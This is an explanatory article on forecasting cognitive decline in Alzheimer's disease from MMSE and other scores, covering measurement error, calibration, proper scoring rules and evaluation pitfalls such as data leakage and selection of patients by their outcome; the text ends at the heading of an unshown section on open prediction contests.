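# Forecasting cognitive decline in Alzheimer's disease with uncertainty estimates

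## Alzheimer's disease, the MMSE and the patients behind the data

Alzheimer's disease is a progressive and eventually fatal brain disease in which nerve cells malfunction and die. It is the most common cause of dementia, a loss of memory, language and reasoning severe enough to interfere with everyday life. People aged 65 and older live on average four to eight years after a diagnosis of Alzheimer's dementia, but some live for 20 years. It is hard to predict at diagnosis how quickly a given person will decline.

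Many research groups have built statistical models to forecast cognitive decline in Alzheimer's disease. These models use a person's brain scan, genes, laboratory values and earlier test results to predict a later score on a cognitive test, often the Mini-Mental State Examination (MMSE), which has a top score of 30. Some models also give a range for the forecast, such as a score of 24 in two years with a 90% chance of falling between 20 and 27. This range can be wrong because the model is poor. It can also be too narrow because a person's scores vary from one sitting to the next, and no model can predict that variation.

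### From normal cognition to dementia

The Alzheimer's Association's *2026 Alzheimer's Disease Facts and Figures* (2026) puts the first brain changes in Alzheimer's disease 20 years or more before memory loss. The hallmarks of the disease are plaques of beta-amyloid protein fragments outside the nerve cells and tangles of an abnormal form of the protein tau inside them. Later the brain loses volume, which is called atrophy. Much of what researchers know about the order of these changes comes from families with rare mutations that make the disease almost certain. Relatives in these families tend to fall ill at about the same age, so researchers can count back from an expected onset. On average, amyloid rose 19 years before expected onset, the brain's use of glucose began to fall 14 years before, and atrophy began about five years before.

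Forecasting studies mostly sort people into three groups: cognitively normal, mild cognitive impairment (MCI) and dementia. Hariharan, Gowda and Anala (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Longitudinal Forecasting of Alzheimer's Disease Progression Using Deep Learning*, give the usual definition of the middle group, which is an objective decline in cognition without a loss of the ability to function. Diagnostic criteria from 2024 use numbered clinical stages instead. In stage 1 a person has abnormal amyloid or tau and no symptoms. Stage 2 brings a slight decline that still leaves test results in the normal range. Stage 3 corresponds roughly to MCI: test results are now abnormal, and the person still manages the bills and the medicines but takes longer over them. Stages 4, 5 and 6 are mild, moderate and severe dementia. (Stage 0 covers people who carry a gene that makes the disease all but inevitable,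 or who have Down syndrome, and whose biomarkers are still normal.)

Some people stay in stage 1 for the rest of their lives, and some with MCI never develop dementia. Depression, untreated sleep apnoea or a drug's side effects can also cause dementia-like symptoms that go away with treatment.

People with Alzheimer's dementia decline at widely different rates. *Annual rates of change for instruments used to assess cognitive function* (2000), a table from the American College of Neuropsychopharmacology (ACNP), lists three groups of patients who lost an average of 2.2, 2.8 and 3.9 MMSE points a year, with standard deviations of 5.0, 4.6 and 3.7. In the group with the slowest average loss, the standard deviation is more than twice the mean, so if the changes followed a bell curve, about a third of those patients scored no worse after a year.

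A large part of the explanation seems to be that few old people with Alzheimer's disease have only that disease. The Alzheimer's Association cites an autopsy study of 447 older people who died with a presumed diagnosis of Alzheimer's dementia. Only 3% had the brain changes of Alzheimer's alone, 82% had those of Alzheimer's and at least one other dementia, and 15% had a different disease altogether. The additional diseases matter for how fast people decline. *Hippocampal GFAP in aging* (2026), which used yearly cognitive tests over an average of 11 years, linked faster decline to tau tangles, Lewy bodies (clumps of a protein called alpha-synuclein) and LATE (a build-up of the protein TDP-43 in brain regions that serve memory), but not to amyloid.

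That is consistent with amyloid, the protein that defines the disease, doing its harm through tau. *Tau mediates the impact of amyloid and vascular disease burden* (2025) found this pattern, with damage to the brain's blood vessels speeding up tau accumulation in people who already had amyloid. In *Defining patient-centered amyloid PET thresholds for the onset of tauopathy* (2026), MMSE scores fell faster in people whose amyloid had passed the levels associated with the spread of tau. Some people also have better cognition than a doctor would expect from their scans. Researchers attribute this to "cognitive reserve", a term that describes the resilience more than it explains it.

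### The Mini-Mental State Examination

Folstein and colleagues published the MMSE in 1975 as a quick bedside measure. It has nineteen items and takes 10 to 15 minutes. The examiner asks about the date and the place, reads out three words for the person to repeat, sets a task such as counting down in sevens, and then asks for the three words again. The test ends with language items and a drawing of two overlapping pentagons to copy. Scores run from 0 to 30, and clinicians commonly take a score below 24 as a sign of impairment.

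The MMSE measures decline poorly at both ends of its scale. Healthy people cluster near the top, so someone with high cognitive ability can decline considerably before their score drops, and severely impaired people cluster at the bottom, where further decline no longer registers. The top matters more for forecasting because most research volunteers score there. A symmetrical uncertainty range around a forecast of 29 can extend past the maximum score of 30. High scores also tend to fall on a second test even when the person's cognition hasn't changed, because unusually good scores are partly due to luck that is unlikely to repeat. A model trained on such scores will learn to forecast this effect, called regression to the mean, along with decline from the disease.

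MMSE scores depend on schooling as well as the state of the brain. In *Genetic drivers of progression in Alzheimer's disease are distinct from disease risk* (2026), an analysis of people with amyloid in the brain, each extra year of education was associated with about 0.09 more MMSE points after adjustment for diagnosis, so eight years would be worth roughly 0.7 points. The real gap may well be bigger, since the adjustment probably absorbs some of it. The effect of ethnicity is harder to quantify. Jannati, Toro-Serey and colleagues (2026), in *Streamlining eligibility assessment for Alzheimer's disease-modifying therapies*, cite studies in which the MMSE misclassified Black and Hispanic older adults as impaired more often than White adults with similar levels of disease, and they blame cultural and educational assumptions in the items. Several of these authors work for Linus Health, which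 sells a competing digital test, so they have an interest in finding fault with the MMSE, though they did not conduct the underlying studies.

The evidence on language is weaker still. The MMSE tests language directly, so a low score in a second language is ambiguous, yet every participant in the two cohorts that Jannati and colleagues analysed had English as a primary language. A constant handicap of a point or two has little effect on a forecast of *change*, because it cancels out. It causes real problems when a decision depends on a fixed cut-off, such as the MMSE limits that some clinics apply to the anti-amyloid drugs.

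### How much a score moves by itself

The standard way to measure random variation in a person's score is to test people twice, close enough together that the disease has had no time to advance. Feeney, Savva and colleagues (2016), in *Measurement Error, Reliability, and Minimum Detectable Change in the Mini-Mental State Examination*, did this with about 130 people aged 55 and over in Ireland, at intervals of one to five months. The standard deviation was 1.77 points between people and 1.02 points within the same person. The within-person figure is called the *standard error of measurement*, or SEM. The test's reliability is the share of the total variance that lies between people, which is 1.77² / (1.77² + 1.02²) = 0.75 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

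Feeney's study deliberately used an interval of months. Alzheimer's patients have good days and bad days, and the long interval counts those fluctuations as noise, as they are when a clinic compares this year's score with last year's. Half of the participants also saw a different nurse the second time, which made no detectable difference to their MMSE scores.

People scored 0.3 points higher on the second sitting. Lee, Lee and Chiu (2022), in *Practice effect and test-retest reliability of the Mini-Mental State Examination-2*, found a gain of 0.7 points over two weeks in 60 people with dementia who took the same form of the test's second edition twice. Another 60 got different words the second time, and their average score did not change. These practice effects are small, but they offset some of the decline that a forecast is meant to predict.

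The data from Lee and colleagues also suggest that the noise is larger in people who are ill. Their standard deviation of 5.74 and reliability of 0.90 imply an SEM of about 1.8 and a smallest detectable change of about 5 points. The paper reports a detectable change of 0.79, but this does not follow from its own formula, and the spread of differences implied by its t-test also points to about 5. Feeney and colleagues found no sign that reliability depended on a person's starting score and thought their figure would also apply to mild and moderate impairment. But half of their participants scored 29 or 30 on the first test, which left little room for a higher score on the second, so the larger figure seems safer for patients.

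*The reliability of assigning individuals to cognitive states* (Marioni, Chatfield and colleagues, 2011) shows what this does in practice in a much bigger British sample. It compared two MMSE scores, typically about two months apart, from 2,275 people aged 65 and over. 78% of people stayed in the same band when the scores were divided into three broad bands of severity, but only 58% did when there were four narrower bands. About as many people moved up as down in the narrower bands, and one person's score changed by twelve points. The middle half of the differences lay between −2 and +2, which would mean an SEM of around 2 if the differences were normally distributed.

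Now take a person with MCI who scores 27 one year and 25 the next. Muir, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *Minimal clinically important difference in Alzheimer's disease*, a review of what counts as a meaningful change, report an SEM of 1.33 from a trial in 769 people with MCI. (A footnote there expands SEM as "standard error of the mean", but the formula beside it is the one for measurement error.) Each of the two scores carries its own error, and the variances add:

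standard deviation of the difference = √(1.33² + 1.33²) = 1.33 × √2 ≈ 1.9 points

A two-point drop is therefore only slightly more than one standard deviation of the noise. If the person had not changed, a drop of two or more points would still occur about 14% of the time, or about 21% after allowing for scores being whole numbers. The 95% range for the true change is the observed drop plus or minus 1.96 × 1.89 = 3.7 points, which runs from a loss of 5.7 to a gain of 1.7. The person's true score could therefore be unchanged, or it could have fallen by more than twice the observed drop.

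The same arithmetic gives a minimum error for every forecast. Even if a model predicted a person's true ability next year exactly, the observed score would vary around it with a standard deviation of 1.33. The model would therefore miss by about 1.1 points on average, and its 90% interval would need to extend 2.2 points either side. Real models do worse because they also have to estimate the person's present state from noisy scores. For a perfectly stable person, a model that carries the last score forward needs an interval of 3.1 points either side. Averaging scores from several earlier visits brings that down towards 2.2, but never below it.

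| People tested | SEM | Smallest reliable change (95%) | Lowest possible mean error | Narrowest honest 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Community adults, 55 and over (Feeney and colleagues) | 1.02 | 2.8 | 0.8 | ±1.7 |
| MCI (trial in Muir and colleagues) | 1.33 | 3.7 | 1.1 | ±2.2 |
| Dementia (from Lee and colleagues) | 1.8 | 5.0 | 1.4 | ±3.0 |

The last two columns assume bell-shaped errors, which is a poor assumption for scores close to 30. If a model's error appears to be below the floor, the model was quite possibly evaluated on many healthy people whose scores hardly vary.

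Forecasting could still work despite this noise, because patients really do decline at different rates. In dementia, noise alone would give yearly changes a standard deviation of about 2.6 points. The standard deviations in the ACNP table are 3.7 to 5.0, and subtracting the variances leaves roughly 2.7 to 4.3 points a year for real differences between patients. Those differences make up between half and three quarters of the variance, and a model could in principle account for them. Clark, Sheppard and colleagues (1999) were more pessimistic in *Variability in annual mini-mental state examination score*. Their 372 American patients with probable Alzheimer's disease lost an average of 3.4 points a year, and they estimated the measurement error at 2.8 points. After four years, 15.8% of the patients had not declined by more than three points. They concluded that the MMSE has limited value for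 tracking an individual over less than three years, and many forecasts look only a year or two ahead.

### Change that matters

A real change in a test score can still be too small to matter. Researchers usually estimate the smallest change that matters by working out how many points correspond to an outside measure, such as a clinician's judgement that the patient has got meaningfully worse. Muir and colleagues found ten studies relevant to this question. For the MMSE, they put this change at a loss of 1 to 2 points in MCI, 2 points in mild Alzheimer's dementia, and 1.4 to 3 points in moderate to severe dementia.

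These thresholds are less certain than they look. The 1-point figure for MCI comes from an analysis by Andrews and colleagues that the reviewers rated at risk of bias, because it was unclear what the clinicians had meant by "meaningful decline". The MCI trial in the table above gave 2 to 3 points. Some of the measures used to set the thresholds are themselves dementia scales, which makes the method circular, and people living with the disease had no direct say in any of the thresholds.

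According to *Assessing individual-level change in dementia research* (2021), the usual framework requires a change to be reliable before it can count as meaningful. But a 2-point loss on the MMSE is meaningful for a person with MCI, even though a single pair of tests cannot reliably detect a loss of less than about 4 points.

Two other scales appear often in forecasting studies, sometimes in place of the MMSE. The ADAS-Cog is a longer cognitive test from drug trials, scored from 0 to 70 in its common version, with higher scores being worse. For the CDR-SB (Clinical Dementia Rating Sum of Boxes), a clinician rates six areas, including memory, hobbies and personal care, from 0 to 3 each. The total runs from 0 to 18, and higher is again worse. In MCI, the smallest change that matters is 2 to 3 points on the ADAS-Cog and 1 point on the CDR-SB. In mild dementia, it is 3 points on the ADAS-Cog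 and 2 on the CDR-SB. *Amyloid-beta-targeting monoclonal antibodies in early Alzheimer's disease* (2026) still uses thresholds that depend on stage. In the MCI trial, the smallest *reliable* change was 7.1 points on the ADAS-Cog and 1.2 on the CDR-SB. The CDR-SB therefore comes closest to detecting a change that matters in one person, and the ADAS-Cog is the furthest from doing so.

### What goes into a forecast

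Most models use the same few measurements, including brain volumes from structural MRI. As the disease advances, the hippocampus, on which memory depends, and the neighbouring entorhinal cortex shrink, while the fluid-filled ventricles expand into the space. Hariharan and colleagues divide these volumes by the volume inside the skull to correct for head size, and also include the thickness of the cortex at four places. Atrophy appears late in the sequence of disease changes, so it is probably a better guide to how far the disease has progressed than to whether it has begun.

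Doctors can measure amyloid and tau with PET scans (which use a radioactive tracer), in the fluid around the brain and spinal cord, or in blood. Amyloid shows whether the disease process has started, while a tau scan shows how far it has spread and is therefore more informative about how fast a patient will decline.

APOE is a gene with three common variants. One of them, ε4, is a strong risk factor for Alzheimer's disease, and models usually include the number of copies a person carries (none, one or two). However, *Genetic drivers of progression in Alzheimer's disease are distinct from disease risk* found no detectable effect of ε4 on the rate of MMSE decline in a sample where everyone had amyloid. If that finding holds, a model without amyloid data may be using APOE mainly as a proxy for whether a person has the disease.

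Age, sex and education are easy to record. Age is a proxy for much unmeasured disease. In *Tau mediates the impact of amyloid and vascular disease burden*, starting age no longer had a significant effect on CDR-SB once the model included biomarkers. Sex matters in combination with tau. *Elevated temporal tau PET predicts faster cognitive decline in women than men* (2026), which studied over 1,000 cognitively normal adults, found that women with high temporal lobe tau declined faster than men with the same amount. Education affects the score itself, as described above.

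Earlier scores on the MMSE and on other tests and questionnaires show a person's current condition and, if there are several, how it is changing, but each score has its own measurement error. Lewy bodies and LATE are both associated with faster decline, but neither is an input in Hariharan's model, so two patients with identical records can decline quite differently.

### ADNI and OASIS-3

Nearly all of this data comes from volunteers in a few research cohorts. The Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI) is a public-private partnership that started in 2003 under Michael Weiner, with sites across the United States and Canada. It aimed to test whether scans, other biological markers and cognitive tests together could track MCI and early Alzheimer's disease. Participants have clinical and cognitive assessments every six to twelve months, depending on the phase of the study, and also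 undergo MRI and PET scans. OASIS-3 combines brain scans with clinical and cognitive records from participants in several studies at Washington University's Knight Alzheimer Disease Research Center in St. Louis.

In *Quantifying generalization error in machine learning prediction of cognitive decline*, Hüppi, Langer and Vieira (2026) selected people from both cohorts who had a baseline MRI scan and at least three clinical visits, and compared the two groups.

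| | ADNI | OASIS-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,237 | 662 |
| Cognitively normal / MCI / dementia | 454 / 607 / 176 | 509 / 12 / 111 |
| Mean age at baseline | 71.5 | 71.2 |
| Mean years of education | 16.2 | 15.7 |
| Mean MMSE at baseline | 27.6 | 28.3 |
| Mean gap between clinical visits (years) | 1.05 | 1.2 |
| Mean MMSE change per year (standard deviation) | −0.67 (1.63) | −0.32 (0.93) |

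The cohorts were similar in age but differed in diagnosis. Half of the ADNI group had mild cognitive impairment, compared with 2% of the OASIS-3 group, and the dementia cases in OASIS-3 included types other than Alzheimer's. Thirty people in OASIS-3 had no recorded diagnosis. Both groups averaged about sixteen years of schooling, which is one of several ways ADNI's volunteers differ from patients at an ordinary clinic. Requiring three visits probably also excluded some of the people who declined fastest, since they are the most likely to stop coming.

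The yearly changes are small relative to the noise. Hüppi and colleagues fitted a straight line through each person's scores, which averages out some of the error, but the ADNI slopes still ranged from a loss of 13.7 points a year to a gain of 5.1. A real recovery of five points a year is hardly credible. At ADNI's average rate of decline, a person would take about five and a half years to lose the 3.7 points that count as a reliable change in MCI. Clark's patients, who all already had a diagnosis of probable Alzheimer's disease, lost nearly that much in one year.

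## How a forecast with stated uncertainty is judged

A *point forecast* of an MMSE score is a single number, such as 24 in two years. A *predictive distribution* gives a probability for every possible score, perhaps 15% for a 24, 14% for a 23 and almost 0% for a 5. A *prediction interval* summarises the distribution as a range that has a stated probability of containing the score. The usual 90% interval leaves a 5% chance of a lower score and a 5% chance of a higher one.

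A point forecast is easy to check by subtracting it from the patient's actual score. A forecast distribution is harder to check because each patient provides only one outcome to compare it with. If a patient's 90% interval runs from 20 to 27 and she scores 19, the interval may have been wrong, or she may be the one patient in ten whose score falls outside a correct interval. Telling these explanations apart requires results from many patients.

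### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) introduces a distinction that most of the forecasting studies use. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from variation in the outcome that the available inputs cannot explain. For example, a woman with MCI might score 25 after a bad night when she would have scored 27 a day earlier, and records from a million other patients would not help a model predict that bad night. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from the model's limited knowledge. A model trained on ADNI's mostly well-educated volunteers has little data on people like a man who left school at 11, so its forecast for him could be badly wrong. Data from more people like him would improve the forecast.

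*Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) points out that whether uncertainty counts as reducible depends heavily on what one defines as knowledge. For instance, if a model's inputs don't include a test for Lewy bodies, the faster decline that goes with them is unexplained variation. Adding the test makes some of that variation predictable.

Machine-learning researchers also usually use "epistemic uncertainty" to mean only uncertainty about the model's parameters after training, according to *Machine Learning* (2025), a review that compares their usage with that of physicists. That figure may not reflect a mistaken assumption built into the model, such as that everyone declines in a straight line. Some models report a separate variance for each kind of uncertainty, but only the total can be tested against a patient's eventual score.

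### Five patients and two models

In an invented example, two models make the same point forecasts for five patients, but with different amounts of uncertainty. Each model puts a normal distribution (a bell curve) around each forecast, with a standard deviation of 1 point in the narrow model and 5 points in the wide one. A 90% interval extends 1.645 standard deviations on either side of the forecast.

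| Patient | Last score | Forecast | Observed | Error | Narrow model, 90% interval | Wide model, 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 29 | 28 | 29 | +1 | 26.4 to 29.6 | 19.8 to 36.2 |
| B | 26 | 26 | 23 | −3 | 24.4 to 27.6 (miss) | 17.8 to 34.2 |
| C | 26 | 25 | 25 | 0 | 23.4 to 26.6 | 16.8 to 33.2 |
| D | 23 | 22 | 24 | +2 | 20.4 to 23.6 (miss) | 13.8 to 30.2 |
| E | 19 | 19 | 15 | −4 | 17.4 to 20.6 (miss) | 10.8 to 27.2 |

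*Mean absolute error* (MAE) is the average size of the errors, whatever their direction. With yᵢ for the observed score of patient i, ŷᵢ for the forecast and n for the number of patients:

MAE = (1/n) Σ |yᵢ − ŷᵢ| = (1 + 3 + 0 + 2 + 4) / 5 = 2.0 points

*Root mean square error* (RMSE) squares the errors before averaging them, so one large error counts for more than several small ones:

RMSE = √((1/n) Σ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)²) = √(30 / 5) = 2.4 points

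*R-squared* (R²) compares the squared errors with the ones that would result from forecasting the group's average score, ȳ, for everybody:

R² = 1 − Σ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ (yᵢ − ȳ)² = 1 − 30 / 104.8 = 0.71

R² is 1 for a perfect model and 0 for a model no better than the group average, but it also depends on how varied the group is. Suppose we add a sixth patient with severe dementia, whose forecast is 7 and observed score is 5. The MAE stays at 2.0, but R² jumps to 0.91. ADNI includes both healthy volunteers and people with dementia, so a high R² there can largely reflect a model's ability to tell these groups apart.

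All three measures are the same for the narrow and the wide model, because none of them uses the stated uncertainty.

### Coverage, calibration and sharpness

*Coverage* does use it:

coverage = (number of patients whose observed score lies inside their interval) / n

The narrow model's 90% intervals contain two of the five scores, a coverage of 40%, so the model is overconfident. The wide model's intervals contain all five. Mobeirek and Mao (2024) call coverage "relative accuracy" in *Uncertainty Quantification in Alzheimer's Disease Progression Modeling*, a study that forecast MMSE scores. Five patients are far too few to judge a model by, since perfectly calibrated 90% intervals would contain all five scores 59% of the time. Even with 50 test patients, the coverage of a perfectly calibrated model would typically fall between 82% and 98%.

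A larger problem is that useless intervals can easily achieve coverage. An interval from 0 to 30 contains every possible MMSE score. Requiring exactly 90% coverage instead of at least 90% doesn't help much, since a model could give every patient the same interval, covering the middle 90% of scores in the cohort. Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon (2018) point out in *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression* that such a forecast is calibrated even though it ignores everything known about the individual.

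Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, use the term "climatological forecast" for one based on historical averages, as in weather forecasting. They simulated 10,000 outcomes and compared this forecast with an ideal one that used all the available information. Both passed the standard calibration check, although the climatological intervals were 41% wider. A forecaster who switched at random between three faulty methods, one too high, one too low and one too spread out, also came very close to passing. Every one of that forecaster's forecasts was wrong, but the faults cancelled out on average. Intervals that are too high for one group of patients and too low for another could pass in the same way, so some studies also report coverage for each subgroup.

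Gneiting and colleagues therefore recommend making forecasts as sharp as possible while keeping them calibrated. *Sharpness* depends only on the forecasts, so one can compute it before any outcome is known. Kuleshov and colleagues define it as the average variance of the predictive distributions, which is 1 for the narrow model and 25 for the wide one. The average interval width is easier to interpret, and is 3.3 MMSE points for the narrow model and 16.4 for the wide one.

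A *calibration curve* shows the results of the coverage check at every level of probability, with stated probability on the horizontal axis and observed coverage on the vertical axis. A perfectly calibrated model's curve lies on the diagonal. For the 50% intervals, which extend 0.674 standard deviations either side of the prediction, coverage is 20% in the narrow model and 80% in the wide one. The narrow model's curve therefore runs mostly below the diagonal, and the wide model's runs above it. *Modelling magnetic material properties with uncertainty-aware neural networks* (2026) gives the usual reading, that a curve below the diagonal means overconfidence and one above it means underconfidence.

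That reading applies only to curves that show central intervals. Kuleshov and colleagues instead plot the share of outcomes that fall below each predicted quantile (the score that the outcome should fall below with a given probability). On that plot, an overconfident model's curve starts above the diagonal and ends below it, so it helps to check the axes first.

The *miscalibration area* condenses the curve into one number:

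miscalibration area = ∫ |observed coverage(p) − p| dp, for p from 0 to 1

The miscalibration area ranges from 0 (perfect calibration) to 0.5 (the worst possible). It is 0.27 for the narrow model and 0.20 for the wide one. Kuleshov and colleagues instead add up the squared gaps at a chosen set of levels. Mobeirek and Mao give that formula but report their results as a miscalibration area, so it is unclear which they computed. *Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling* (2025) warns that the area does not distinguish intervals of the wrong width from distributions of the wrong shape. This matters for the MMSE because no symmetrical bell curve fits forecasts close to the maximum score.

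The stated uncertainty should also distinguish patients whose forecasts are likely to be accurate from those whose forecasts are not. One can check this by discarding the least certain forecasts and seeing whether the average error of the rest goes down. *Modelling magnetic material properties with uncertainty-aware neural networks* calls this a confidence curve. Both models in the example would fail this check because each gives all five patients the same standard deviation.

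### Scoring the whole distribution

A *proper scoring rule* combines calibration and sharpness in one number. A rule is proper if forecasters get the best expected score by stating the distribution they believe, so they can't expect to gain by making their intervals wider or narrower. *Evaluating Probabilistic Forecasts with scoringRules* (Jordan, Krüger and Lerch, 2017) describes the two most common rules, and for both a lower score is better.

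The *negative log-likelihood* (NLL) depends on the probability density f that the forecast gave to the score that actually occurred:

NLL = −ln f(y), which for a normal forecast is ½ ln(2πσ²) + (y − ŷ)² / (2σ²)

The first term grows with the standard deviation σ, so it penalizes wide forecasts. The second penalizes errors that are large relative to σ. Patient E scored four points below the forecast, so the total penalty is 0.92 + 16/2 = 8.92 for the narrow model and 2.53 + 16/50 = 2.85 for the wide model.

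The *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS) uses the cumulative distribution F, which gives the forecast probability of a score of z or less:

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

The term 1{y ≤ z} is 0 below the observed score and 1 from there upwards, so the CRPS measures the gap between the forecast curve and a perfectly informed one. Its unit is MMSE points. For a forecast that consists of a single value it reduces to the absolute error, as *Simplifying Random Forests' Probabilistic Forecasts* (2024) notes, so one can compare it directly with the MAE of an ordinary model. Jordan and colleagues give a closed formula for a normal forecast, with t = (y − ŷ)/σ, φ for the standard bell curve and Φ for its cumulative version:

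CRPS = σ [t(2Φ(t) − 1) + 2φ(t) − 1/√π]

For patient E in the wide model, t is −0.8 and the CRPS is 5 × (0.461 + 0.579 − 0.564) = 2.4 points. In the narrow model, the CRPS is 3.4 points.

The *interval score* can be used for studies that publish only intervals. For a 90% interval, it is the width of the interval plus 20 times the distance by which the outcome falls outside it. The table gives the averages over all five patients and adds a third model with the same point forecasts and a standard deviation of 2.5.

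| Measure | Narrow (SD 1) | Middle (SD 2.5) | Wide (SD 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Coverage of 50% intervals | 20% | 40% | 80% |
| Coverage of 90% intervals | 40% | 100% | 100% |
| Miscalibration area | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| Width of 90% intervals | 3.3 | 8.2 | 16.4 |
| NLL | 3.92 | 2.32 | 2.65 |
| CRPS | 1.63 | 1.42 | 1.63 |
| Interval score | 19.6 | 8.2 | 16.4 |

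The 90% coverage is the same for the middle and the wide model, though one set of intervals is twice as wide as the other. All three scoring rules favour the middle model. (It has an unfair advantage, since 2.5 is close to the RMSE of these very patients. A real model has to estimate its standard deviation from other people.)

The rules rank the other two models differently. The narrow model has by far the worst NLL, mainly because of patients B and E, but it ties with the wide model on the CRPS. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022) describes the CRPS in a way that fits this result, as penalising overconfidence and underconfidence similarly and remaining stable when there are outliers. The better rule depends on how the forecast will be used. If a family will plan around the interval, a confident and badly wrong forecast probably deserves the heavier penalty that the NLL gives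 it.

Such disagreements also occur in practice. In *Uncertainty Toolbox*, Chung, Char and colleagues (2021) trained the same kind of neural network four times on artificial data with a known noise level, each time to optimize a different scoring rule. One network came second of the four on the CRPS but last on the NLL. The network trained on the NLL overestimated the uncertainty, at 1.45 against a true value of 0.83, and the one trained on the CRPS underestimated it, at 0.73. Their average calibration errors were almost identical, at 0.057 and 0.056. Chung and colleagues conclude that researchers should report several measures together. This seems right, and a study that reports only one deserves some suspicion.

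### Choices that flatter a model

All of these measures assume that the test patients resemble the people for whom a clinic would use the model, and that the model was not trained on any of the test patients' data. Each ADNI participant has several rows of data, one per visit. If a researcher shuffles the rows before splitting them, the same person's visits can end up in both the training and test sets. The model might then match the person instead of finding patterns of disease. *A deep learning MRI approach outperforms other biomarkers of prodromal Alzheimer's disease* gives this reason for splitting its data by participant.

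Most evidence on the size of this effect concerns diagnosis, not MMSE forecasts. Young, Gates and colleagues (2025) reviewed 44 studies in *Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis*. Studies that clearly split their data by person reported accuracies of 66% to 90%, compared with 95% to 99% for those at high risk of leakage. The studies differ in many other ways, so the most informative result is from a single study that tried both methods. Its accuracy fell from 94% to 66% when the data were split by person. The extreme cases involve very few people. For example, *Effect of data leakage in brain MRI classification* lists a model with 98% accuracy on data from 56 people, which its developers had split by brain slice.

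Young and colleagues report that high-risk methods fell from 66.7% of studies in 2016–2019 to 9.5% in 2022–2023, but the earlier period contains only three studies. Poor reporting makes it hard to tell how common these methods are now. About 31% of the studies reviewed in *From Single-Modal to Multi-Modal Artificial Intelligence in Alzheimer's Disease* cut their scans into slices or patches, and few of the neural-network studies that did so reported splitting their data by participant. Leakage also affects forecast intervals, because developers who set the width of their intervals from errors on a leaky test set will make them too narrow for new patients.

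Imputation can leak information less obviously. Many ADNI records have gaps, and researchers often fill them with a model that learns from the rest of the data. If they fit that model before setting the test patients aside, the test patients influence the training data. Mobeirek and Mao report that they imputed missing values, standardised the data and then split it. Standardising 512 patients together probably makes little difference. Imputation could matter more, particularly if the method uses later visits to fill gaps at the first one, because the filled-in value would then carry information about the future. Researchers can prevent these leaks by fitting every such step on the training patients and applying it unchanged to the others.

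A model should also be compared with a forecast that the score will stay the same. MMSE scores in ADNI fall slowly on average, so this forecast is strong over short periods. In the five-patient example, carrying the last score forward gives errors of 0, 3, 1, 1 and 4 points. Its MAE is 1.8 and its R² is 0.74, both slightly better than the model's 2.0 and 0.71, even though the model's R² looked respectable on its own. Mobeirek and Mao compare their four methods with an ordinary neural network but not with an unchanged score. A fair comparison of intervals would also give the unchanged score its own interval, based on how much other patients' scores moved over the same period.

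### Selecting patients by their outcome: the single-MRI study

Researchers can also make a model look better than it is by choosing test patients based on what later happened to them. Mobeirek and Mao did this mildly by requiring five consecutive yearly visits, which left 512 of 2,155 patients and excluded anyone who died or dropped out early. In *Predicting categorical and continuous Alzheimer's disease outcomes from a single MRI scan*, Ma, Pabalan and colleagues (2026) chose test patients directly by their later outcomes.

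Ma and colleagues aimed to predict present and future scores on an 11-part version of the ADAS-Cog, on which higher scores are worse. Their model used one MRI scan and the person's age, sex, education and marital status, but no earlier test results. It combined a neural network, which learned to divide the scan into grey matter, white matter and fluid while also predicting the score, with a set of decision trees that processed the demographic data.

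Much of Ma and colleagues' evaluation was careful. They split 1,950 ADNI participants by person and set 195 aside for the final test. Only 9% of that test set was cognitively normal, compared with 24% of the training set, which is odd for a random split. For the *present* ADAS-Cog score, one of the two best versions of the model had an R² of 0.82 and an MAE of 2.48 points, and the other had an R² of 0.80 and an MAE of 2.29. Demographic data alone gave an R² below 0.3. They also tested a model on 331 healthy people from a cohort in Dallas, where the MAE fell to 1.69 and R² fell to 0.63. They attribute the drop in R² to differences in scanners and population, but the narrower range of scores among healthy people would lower R² by itself.

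Forecasting was a separate task. For each person they fitted a rate of change, α, to the observed scores:

ADAS-Cog after time T = ADAS-Cog at baseline × e^(αT)

The model then predicted α from the baseline data. Ma and colleagues call some forecasts, which combined the predicted α with the person's known baseline score, "highly accurate" up to 24 months. But setting α to zero gives a forecast of no change, and without a comparison against that forecast, it is unclear how much of the accuracy came from the baseline score. A harder test used a baseline score that the model estimated from the scan. R² was then about 0.6 at 24 months and about 0.5 at 36 months, which they describe as among the highest reported.

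Those figures leave out some patients. For the forecasting analysis, Ma and colleagues removed participants with MCI or Alzheimer's disease whose ADAS-Cog scores had improved over time, attributing the improvement to "operator noise". That may well be the cause in most cases, but noise also makes some patients look worse than they are, and this filter does not remove them.

A rough calculation shows how much excluding patients who appear to improve can matter. In the MCI trial described earlier, the smallest reliable change on the ADAS-Cog was 7.1 points, which implies that the difference between two tests has a standard deviation of about 3.6 points from noise alone. If every patient truly declined by one point, about 39% would still appear to improve. Excluding them would raise the average measured decline from 1 point to 3.3 and lower the standard deviation from 3.6 to 2.4. The data would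 look more predictable, but a model trained on them would forecast more than three times the true decline. The effect in the actual study was probably smaller, since fitting a curve through several visits averages out some of the noise.

A clinic could not apply this filter, because nobody knows at the first visit whose score will improve. Some patients also really do improve, for example after treatment for depression. Any prediction interval derived from only the remaining patients would leave out improvement. Keeping everyone in the test set and having the model account for measurement error would avoid the problem. Reporting the results with and without the filter would at least show how large the problem is.

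Forecasts of change tend to look much weaker than forecasts of a future score. Ma and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Arvidsson and colleagues predicted the slope of people's MMSE scores over four years from brain volumes and other data. The predictions had an R² of 0.175 on the test set and 0.044 on people from outside the original sample.

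## Two open contests in predicting cognitive scores

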